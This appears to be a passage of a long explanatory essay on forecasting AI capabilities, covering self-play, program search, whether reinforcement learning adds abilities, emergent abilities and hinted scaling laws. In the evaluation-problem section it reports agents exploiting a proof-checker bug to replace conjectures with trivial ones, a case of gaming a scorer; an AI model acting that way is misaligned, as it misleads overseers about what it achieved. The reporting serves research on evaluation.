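Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers. It made winning moves that professionals would almost never have played. People who studied those moves did better against it, but training kept producing new strategies that beat even them. The researchers stress that AlphaGo's open-endedness is narrow, because playing Go against itself can't produce discoveries in science or technology that combine several fields.

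Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because the opponent is always exactly as good as the player. The program wins about half of its games however strong it gets, so it can learn from every result. Genewein and colleagues think a similar loop might work for language models. A developer would use extra computation to improve a model's answers, then train the next model on the improved answers. However, the rules of Go determine who has won, while most questions people ask a language model have no rule that determines which answer is better.

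### Searching for programs

FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, search for solutions to problems where a computer can measure how good a solution is. A language model writes many short programs. An automatic scorer runs each one and gives it a number, and the best programs go back into the prompt as examples to improve on. The process doesn't require changing the model's weights.

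One problem given to FunSearch was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, so that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points. The best previously known solution had 496, and FunSearch found one with 512. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49.

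These improvements look small, but nobody had taught them to the model. The model also doesn't need to be better than people on average. If one program in 10,000 improves on the best so far, a million attempts give about a hundred improvements. An automatic scorer that takes a second per program scores a million in 12 days on one machine, while a person who needed ten minutes for each would take about 80 working years. So the scorer matters at least as much as the model that writes the programs.

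By 2026, researchers had moved on to questions that no program can score exactly. Genewein and colleagues mention a system in which AI agents hold tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. The winning drug still has to be tested in patients, which is the slowest and most expensive part of the scoring.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check changes the model's weights, but it can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only brings out those the base model already had.

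Much of the argument turns on a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* each time, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A model that succeeds 2% of the time will almost certainly (99.4%) succeed at least once in 256 attempts. A made-up test with two problems shows why this matters:

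| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the score on a single attempt. But it has also cost the model its one route to solving problem B.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. On mathematics, programming and visual puzzles, the trained models solved more problems than their base models when both had few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models'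 solutions.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since a model that tries often enough will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in one set of school mathematics. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model had done so for 23 out of 25. In contrast, distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, did extend what the model could solve.

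There is a simple reason why practice on hard problems might fail. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With one success in eight attempts, the right answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so training pushes the model towards the right one. With eight failures every advantage is zero, and the rewards teach the model nothing. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of such groups contain only failures. Self-play avoids this because the opponent is never out of reach.

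Outside help can get training started. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They trained it on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of these, then applied reinforcement learning, and ran this cycle three times. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The gain is large for so few worked solutions. But a company that already has the strongest model can't get solutions from a stronger one, and would need human experts, hints or search to supply the first successes.

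The best case for new abilities comes from combining skills. Qu (2026) recounts in *Primitives and Paths* that Yuan and colleagues taught models two operations, *f* and *g*, separately and withheld the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). For instance, if *f* reverses a word and *g* doubles its last letter, the combination doubles the last letter and then reverses the result. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine such operations, and they could transfer this skill to new settings. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on puzzles that involve reaching a target from given numbers, such as 21 from 3, 4 and 9 (9 + 3 × 4). The models then solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, using arrangements of steps that were new to them.

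Other attempts to teach models to combine skills failed or only partly succeeded. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored over 69% on two skills they had practised separately, but in almost all cases couldn't solve problems that needed both. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model go from chaining two subproblems to chaining three to five, but only if it had first seen worked two-part examples. Without those examples, the model didn't improve, even though it could solve each subproblem.

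Some of the difference seems to come from the tasks the model practises on. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on tasks that mixed insertions with deletions taught models to switch between the two, while practice on single steps gave little or no gain on mixed tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on two-part mathematics problems and tested them on three-part ones. Compared with practice on ordinary problems, this raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so the base models might still have solved the same problems if given several hundred.

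Once a system has the basic skills, learning to combine them may not take much data. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tried sets of 50 to 12,800 compound examples, the largest less than a tenth of those available, and concluded that combining skills took remarkably few examples.

Qu argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has all the component skills but never combines them, training may teach the combination, but only if the model happens to produce a complete solution that can be rewarded. If it lacks a component skill, it needs other training first. Qu's experiments with three small models on made-up tasks are consistent with this. Models that reliably performed every component skill still failed to improve when no complete solution appeared during training,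 but they did improve after being given a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills.

This is a sensible way to reconcile the results, and it also shows that merely bringing out an ability can be a very large change. If a solution has 200 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.9<sup>200</sup>, or less than one in a billion. If training on easier problems raises the rate to 99% per step, the chance becomes 13%. The model can then complete a solution that nobody would have seen the base model complete, even though none of the steps is new.

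The pessimistic findings are useful to forecasters. If reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes reliable, a developer can foresee much of what training will bring out by giving the base model several hundred attempts at each problem. This method would miss new combinations and long solutions like the one above. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to the largest models, because most of the models tested had 32 billion weights or fewer. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and interaction with an environment might add abilities. Either way, the gap between GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss, shows that bringing out abilities can improve a model a great deal.

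### The abstraction barrier

A system that exceeds people in these ways may still be limited to human concepts. Genewein and colleagues discuss the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force and cause from their experience of the world, and models receive these ready-made, as words. According to Lerchner, computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because only an agent that has experiences can connect symbols with physical reality. If he is right, models trained on human concepts could recombine them faster than any person but couldn't go beyond them.

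Genewein and colleagues consider a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They find it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That seems right, but people with the same knowledge couldn't have done it either. It took them 228 years to get from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity, and on the way they measured the speed of light and a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. The imaginary model lacks these measurements as well as the concepts. A fairer test would give it a telescope, or at least the astronomer Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, and see whether it arrived at Kepler's laws. Kepler's own answer used the ellipse, a curve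 the ancient Greeks had already studied, so some great discoveries need no new basic concept. (Newton's mechanics did need some.)

AlphaZero is an obvious counterexample, since it learned strategies that were new to people without seeing any human games. Lerchner could answer that people supplied the board, the pieces and the definition of winning, so they had already done the hard work of turning the world into symbols. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the matter either, because they mostly answer questions that people had already posed. Networks that learn from raw images do form their own detectors for edges and textures, which is abstraction from raw data, but it is still far from the concept of force.

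The claim about experience matters less for forecasting than it might seem. If a machine produced a theory that predicted measurements better than ours, its lack of experience wouldn't make the predictions worse. The testable part of the claim is that a system trained on human text can't form useful concepts that aren't in the text. This limit is plausible for a system trained on a fixed body of text, and Hughes and colleagues also doubt that ever larger fixed datasets will produce open-endedness. It is much less plausible for a system that runs experiments and learns from the results. Waiting for those results would slow the system down but wouldn't confine it to human ideas. Genewein and colleagues add that even if each system stayed near the human level, large numbers of fast copies might together go far beyond it.

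### The evaluation problem

Every method for exceeding the people a system learned from needs a way to score results. The rules of Go determine who wins, FunSearch used a scorer, and reinforcement learning compares results with known answers. There is no good enough way to score general, superhuman work. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could stall progress.

People can train a system to outperform them when checking an answer is far easier than finding one, as with 3-SAT. But suppose a model writes a 20-year economic plan that is better than any economist's. Economists might not recognise it as better, and if their ratings are the reward, training will favour the plans they like.

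Even small scoring errors matter when right answers are rare. Suppose a model gets one answer in 10,000 right, and the scorer accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. Out of a million answers, it accepts 100 right ones and about 1,000 wrong ones, so about ten in eleven of the rewarded answers are wrong. That share rises on harder problems, because right answers are rarer. Training then makes the model better at producing wrong answers that the scorer accepts.

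Genewein and colleagues describe a case from 2026 in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents quickly adopted the method. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. The experiment suggests that AI systems could help police a scorer. It also shows that even a proof checker, about the most reliable kind of scorer, can have flaws that AI systems will find with enough attempts.

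One way around the problem is to have systems compete with each other, because a chess game can be scored without a judge who plays better than the players. This only works if the contest has a clear winner. Genewein and colleagues also suggest using a goal with no upper limit, such as scientific progress, but feedback on such a goal is sparse and slow. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and the eclipse observations that made it famous came in 1919. A system that waited four years for each reward would have little to learn from.

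## Experiments on abilities that appear suddenly

The choice of score affects both what a system learns and how suddenly it seems to improve. Since 2022, researchers have argued about tasks that language models fail almost completely below a certain size but do fairly well above it. If these jumps are real, a developer who tests small models may learn nothing about what the next large one can do. If they result from the scoring, a better score would have shown the ability developing in smaller models.

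### Abilities that small models lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. They called these abilities emergent and argued that extrapolating from smaller models' scores would not have predicted them. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they had 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

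Results on the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences, misled GPT-3's developers. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. The developers suspected that the network's design or the way they had trained it was the cause, and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later scored well above chance without such a redesign, so more scale had been enough.

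Some techniques also help only when a model is large enough. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps helped with mathematical word problems only above roughly 100 billion weights. But these thresholds aren't fixed. In early experiments, training models to follow instructions harmed the performance of those with 8 billion weights or fewer and helped one with 68 billion, but another group soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design.

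### All ten tokens right

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed many of these jumps to how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup> and makes 10(1 − *p*) mistakes on average. A steady rise in *p* can therefore look like a sudden jump when only perfect answers count, even though the average number of mistakes falls steadily.

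| Accuracy per token | Perfect answers | Average mistakes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 65% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column falls steadily. The middle column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even though the model did not change suddenly.

A short test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with 50% accuracy per token gets about one answer in 1,000 completely right, so it has a 91% chance of getting none right on a test of 100 questions. The test would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of at least one success.

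Schaeffer and colleagues checked both effects on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also produced a jump on purpose in small networks that compress and rebuild images. These networks get steadily more accurate as they grow, but the share of images rebuilt to within a fixed error rises abruptly at the right cutoff.

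Their survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, supports the same conclusion. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. This would be weaker evidence if most tasks used those two scores. Some jumps may also be flukes, because about 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 families of models make 88,000 possible combinations, and a few of those will look dramatic by chance.

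Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six tasks where the small models' scores were flat, the probability those models gave to the right answers was still rising. But they thought the scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, since abilities also emerged on tasks where the model only has to choose a category, not write a long answer. The mirage paper's argument can also cover these tasks, because choosing a category is scored as all or nothing too. A model that raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 45% gets no credit if it gives another option 50%.

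### Why a smooth curve is little comfort

People who want a task completed, or fear that it will be, don't care much about accuracy per token. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. The rise from 11% to 60% in completed tasks matters more to these people than the gentle rise from 80% to 95% in accuracy per token that produced it. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei makes this point about arithmetic, and the computer scientist Tianshi Li adds that the abilities remain unpredictable as long as nobody can tell in advance which scores will jump.

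Measuring accuracy per token gives a forecaster an earlier warning, but using that accuracy to forecast finished tasks magnifies any error. If a forecast of 99% accuracy per token is off by up to half a percentage point in either direction, the share of perfect 200-token answers could range from 5% to 37%.

The conversion also assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. Suppose a model gets every token right on half of the problems and 60% of tokens right on the other half. Its average is 80%, as in the table, but it gives perfect answers about 50% of the time, not the 11% the conversion predicts. So even a perfect forecast of the smooth score wouldn't be enough to predict how many tasks the model can finish. The same multiplication applies to skills. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites a finding that an ability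 composed of several smoothly improving skills will itself seem to emerge.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

Later work has found some jumps that are real, which the mirage paper didn't rule out. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, by accuracy, by the probability given to the right answer, and by the Brier score. All three measures stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. By contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues had found that using the Brier score removed the jump for LaMDA on BIG-Bench tasks. Both results can be right because the tasks were different.

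Other evidence comes from tracking a single model during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point. That would be unlikely if the scoring method caused the jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all. The review leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

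A real jump in performance can come from learning a minor skill, though. To do well on MMLU, a model has to know some law or history, but it also has to respond with one of the offered letters. A model that already knows plenty of history and then learns only this answer format will improve abruptly on any metric.

### The same training, different results

Most studies of scale train one model of each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds. The runs at each size used the same data and settings and differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data.

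For one task, addition, the researchers trained models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 runs at each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that carried over to longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models got larger, but the typical run went abruptly from failure to success once the successful group became the larger one.

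Suppose, for example, that a developer trains one model at each of five sizes and graphs the results. The chances of learning a task, from the smallest model to the largest, are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The first success comes at the second size 27% of the time, at the third 32% and at the fourth 22%. It will look like a threshold, but a second set of runs would probably put it at a different size. In about four cases out of ten, a larger model will fail at the task after a smaller one has learned it.

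Zhao and colleagues also found a real but much lower threshold. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them. Successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, well before success became typical. A developer who trained only one model of each size would probably have missed these successes and overestimated the minimum size.

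The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the strict score with a continuous one based on the model's highest loss on any token in each answer. So these jumps aren't a mirage in the earlier sense, but they also don't fit the original idea of emergence, in which an ability appears suddenly at a particular model size.

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a finished model with half a billion weights, scrambled its final layers and trained it again on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and the other reached at least 25%. With more than 20%, every run reached about 25% or higher, as did every run of a model three times as large with only 10%. The differences between runs were really random,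 but because guessing among four options gives 25%, they mainly reflected whether a model had learned the modest skill of responding with a letter at all.

Small networks trained to turn statements into questions differed more fundamentally, in the rule they learned. The training examples, such as turning "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order. Researchers then tested the networks on new sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. Most of the larger networks got 100% of them right, but some got 0% because they consistently applied the word-order rule.

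Pretraining loss would not have revealed the difference. In the MMLU experiment, the 80 runs' losses on their training text formed a single smooth hump, while their losses on the exam questions formed clusters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on the regularity that models with the same pretraining loss on the same data have the same capabilities. The MMLU result is in tension with that regularity, which may hold for averages over many tasks but fail for a particular one.

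It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest models. In nearly all of these experiments, larger models learned the skill more reliably, so a frontier model has probably learned any skill that small models learn in half of their training runs. But there may be harder skills that frontier models also learn in only some runs. A company that trains its largest model once can't tell from the result whether another run would have produced different skills.

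### Attention patterns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears, focusing on a mechanism called attention. Transformers, the usual type of language model, process each token partly by drawing on earlier ones. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much the head takes from it. One head might give most weight to the previous token, and another to the last place where the same word occurred.

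The researchers used Pythia, a set of public models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten models of each size that began from different random starts. One task was to continue a repeated series. For example, after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the next token should be 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some of the smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. When a model did learn it, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

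To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues did a kind of transplant:

1. They took the first saved copy of a model that could do the task and the copy just before it, which couldn't.
2. They gave both copies the same text and recorded where each attention head of the later copy was looking.
3. They made one head of the earlier copy look at those places instead, left everything else in it alone, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
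4. They did this for every head, picked the 16 that helped most, and transplanted those patterns together.

The transplant gave the model most of the ability before it would have learned it by itself. In the repeated series, one of the important heads had learned to look at the previous token and another to find the text to copy, and the model needed both. In another task, the model had to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. One head had been looking mostly at the wrong name and switched to the right one.

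These results show that attention was the last thing the models lacked, but not that it was the only hard thing to learn, because the two copies were usually just 1,000 training steps apart and the earlier one already had everything else it needed. The method also can't be used to predict an ability, since the pattern comes from a model that already has it. Baherwani and colleagues add that their models have fewer than a billion weights and that the tasks are simple.

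A second set of experiments suggests why the change is so abrupt. The researchers trained small transformers on strings of 16 random bits. Each output bit depended on a hidden subset of the input bits, and was 1 if an odd number of the bits in that subset were 1. If the subset has three bits, a network that uses only two of them does no better than chance, because the third can always flip the result. Its loss therefore hardly falls until it uses all three.

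The transformers also tended to do worse when there were more possible selections. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. The transformers learned selections of three, struggled with selections of about eight, and with 32 bits learned almost nothing except the simplest cases, such as a single bit or all of them. With 16 bits and selections of eight, a transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

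Networks with more heads did better, and the researchers suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately. If so, the odds of success would rise smoothly as models grow. For example, if each head had a 5% chance of finding the pattern during training, a model with 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time and one with 32 heads 81% of the time. Each run would still either find the pattern or not, which matches the gradual change in odds and abrupt outcomes that Zhao and colleagues found.

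There may also be signs of progress before the jump. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually formed useful internal features while their performance was still poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Someone who knew which features to look for could have predicted the ability, but it is hard to know in advance which features matter.

### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

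If models learn abruptly, why does pretraining loss fall so smoothly? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth curve is the sum of a great many jumps. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the *k*th most useful piece matters for a share of tokens proportional to

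*k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>

then the reducible loss that remains after the model has learned *n* pieces is proportional to the sum of the shares still missing, which is roughly

*n*<sup>−α</sup>

Scaling laws describe this kind of smooth curve. When α is 1, about 6% of the reducible loss remains after 10 pieces and about 0.6% after 100. The 101st piece removes about 1% of what is left, and later pieces remove even less, so individual steps soon become too small to see.

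Michaud and colleagues built a test case out of 500 small puzzles, some much more common in the training data than others. Their networks learned each puzzle abruptly, the common ones first, but the average loss fell smoothly.

The pattern is less clear in real language. In Pythia models with up to 6.4 billion weights, the loss on some individual tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues explain this by saying that most tokens depend on several pieces of knowledge. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any gradual curve. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how fast loss falls as models grow, but usually underestimates how fast it falls as training continues.

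For forecasting, the smoothness of the loss curve matters more than whether knowledge really comes in indivisible pieces. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. Average loss falls by 0.00004. OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling by about 0.022 a year before 2026, so this skill would account for less than a day's progress. Nobody could detect it in the curve, even though it might be the skill that makes a model useful to a chemist.

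The theory suggests a way to predict the order in which abilities arrive. If a model needs 10,000 examples of a skill and the skill comes up once in a billion tokens, the training data must contain about 10 trillion tokens. But nobody has a list of the skills that language requires or knows how often each one comes up.

### Forecasting a score before it leaves zero

A forecaster with three small models that score 0%, 0% and 1% has almost nothing to extrapolate from. Lourie and colleagues mention an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably enough with scale for a scaling law to work. They also show that careless experiments can easily hide a real trend. Small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could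 not see a scaling law for pretraining loss. With 64 combinations they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate.

When models score zero on a task, researchers can instead track the probability the model assigns to the right answer. This gives an early signal, but the mirage debate shows that it measures something slightly different from what they want to know. Researchers can also let the model attempt each problem many times. This can reveal a success rate as low as one in 10,000, but it takes tens of thousands of attempts per problem to measure a rate that low.

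Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that a little extra training can bring an ability out early. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A model that scores no better than chance when it sees a few examples in its prompt may do better than chance after fine-tuning, and the more examples it trains on, the weaker the model can be. They describe the score with a line that is flat and then rises:

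score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0)

*B* is the score of a model that can't do the task, *A* is the slope, and *E* is the pretraining loss at which the ability emerges. *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)<sup>*a*</sup> + *c*

with *k*, *a* and *c* fitted to the data. Imagine that a task emerges at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, at 2.1 after 1,600 and at 2.0 after 400. Every fourfold cut in examples then costs 0.1. Extending the line down to six examples, about as many as fit comfortably in a prompt, gives a loss of 1.7, so that is where the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

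Snell and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks where larger models had already shown the jump. They predicted the loss at which it occurs to within 0.1, and often much more closely. In the best cases, they could predict the jump using models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. Training computation has recently grown fourfold each year, so this gives roughly one year's warning.

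### Hinted scaling laws

A newer method makes the test easier instead of training the model for it. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford give models help, such as part of the solution, and measure how much each one needs. The hint level *H* is the amount of help, and *H* = 0 is the original test.

They tried three kinds of hint. Take the problem "A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls. How many are left?", with the solution "Three trays of twelve make thirty-six rolls. Subtract the twenty that were sold." (The researchers reword solutions so that they don't give away the final answer.)

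- Truncation shows the model the beginning of the solution. At *H* = 0.5 it sees about the first half, here roughly the first sentence.
- Masking shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words blanked out. At *H* = 0.5, half of the words are missing.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, help to choose each token. Every model gives each possible next token a numerical score, called a logit, and the method adds *H* times the teacher's scores to the model's own.

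Logit mixing in effect multiplies the two models' probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the small model gives the right one a probability of 10% while the teacher gives it 90%. The mixture then gives it 25% at *H* = 0.5, 50% at *H* = 1 and 90% at *H* = 2.

With hints, models that score near zero on the original test start getting answers right, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level. More help also does much the same thing as more computation. The researchers therefore fit a single formula to all the sizes and hint levels at once:

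accuracy = max(*F*, *B* + (*A* − *B*) × σ(β<sub>1</sub>*C* + β<sub>2</sub>*H* + β<sub>3</sub>))

Here *C* is the logarithm (to base 10) of the training computation, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. *F* is a floor for models that can't do the task at all, *A* and *B* are the upper and lower ends of the curve, and the three β values determine where it rises and how steeply. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, one enters its training computation and sets *H* to zero.

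Invented numbers make the idea clearer. Let β<sub>1</sub> be 2, β<sub>2</sub> be 8 and β<sub>3</sub> be −47, with *A* equal to 1 and both *B* and *F* equal to 0. The formula then gives these accuracies:

| Training computation (operations) | No hint | Half the solution | Three quarters | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.002% | 0.09% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.01% | 0.7% | 5% | 27% |
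| 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.09% | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| 10<sup>23</sup> (forecast) | 27% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

On a test of 1,000 questions, the three small models would get zero or one right without hints, and no one could find a trend in those scores. The other columns show that ten times the computation helps as much as giving a model another quarter of the solution. A thousand times the computation therefore helps as much as three quarters of the solution, so the large model without hints should score 27%, the same as the 10<sup>20</sup> model with three quarters of the solution.

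The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained by one recipe with between 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest model got 25.9% of the problems right. The researchers used logit mixing to forecast that score to within 3 percentage points from models with up to 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a thousandth of the largest model's computation. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when fitted to models with up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

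Across Delphi and four families of released models, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. For example, an ordinary scaling law fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-weight model would solve almost every problem on AIME, a mathematics competition. The model solved 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 percentage points.

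Random differences between training runs mattered here too. For most sizes of Delphi, the researchers averaged over three runs with different seeds, which gave a mean error of 3.3 points across all their forecasts with logit mixing. When they used only the original run at most sizes, the error was 10.2 points. A company that wants reliable forecasts would therefore have to train its small models several times, which is affordable, but it would still have only one run of its large model, and that run's result would depend partly on chance.

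A thousandfold increase takes about five years at fourfold growth a year, compared with one year for the fine-tuning method. The comparison is loose, because Snell and colleagues predicted when a score would start to rise, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the score itself, and the two groups used different models. Hints also take less work to set up, since truncation and masking only require a change to the prompt, while fine-tuning requires a set of training examples and many training runs.

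There are reasons to expect worse results in practice. The large models already existed, so none of these predictions were about future models. Delphi is the only one of the five families that its developers designed for studying scale, and companies change their recipe from one model to the next. The main comparison also leaves out cases in which every model in a family scored zero. This is reasonable for measuring errors on scores that do rise, but the headline figures therefore don't measure how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

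The best Delphi forecast also needed a teacher, a public model to which the researchers gave the full solutions. Small Delphi models made little use of written hints, and those below 10<sup>22</sup> operations got at most 12% right under truncation even when given the entire solution. Beyond a tenfold increase in computation, masking alone forecast scores that were too low and truncation alone forecast scores that were too high, but the average of the two was fairly accurate.

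### Problems that nobody has solved

Truncation and masking require a solution to start from, while logit mixing requires only a teacher that is clearly better at the task. No such teacher exists for a problem that no person or model has solved. Van Adrichem and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts rely on benchmarks with checked, readable solutions, and they expect it to become harder to build such benchmarks that leading models can't already solve. They don't test what happens when no human solution exists, so any answer for that case is an inference.

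The most obvious substitute is a set of solved problems of the same kind, such as theorems that mathematicians proved last year. A forecaster could measure how much help models need on these, but would still have to guess how much harder the open problems are, since those have resisted everyone who tried to solve them.

Partial hints might help a little. For a famous conjecture, researchers could give a model the lemmas that experts expect a proof to use, but the experts may expect the wrong ones. In September 2026, for example, most of the experts who could have offered hints for solving 3-SAT in subexponential time believed that no such algorithm existed.

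After an AI system has found a solution and a proof checker has accepted it, anyone can turn it into hints. By then the first model with the ability exists, so the hints can only help forecast when smaller or cheaper models will catch up. Researchers could still use them to study whether the ability developed gradually. They could take the proofs of 2026 and a series of older models that had never seen them, and measure how much of each proof every model needs before it can complete the rest. If the amount shrank steadily from one model to the next, the breakthrough had been approaching gradually and only the all-or-nothing score concealed it. If the older models all needed nearly the whole proof and the newest needed none, this kind of measurement would not have given a warning.

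## What progress records show about jumps

If AI systems had been progressing gradually toward the proofs of 2026, older records of AI progress might show it. Most of these records trend upward, so one needs a way to distinguish a jump from the expected rise.

### Counting jumps in years

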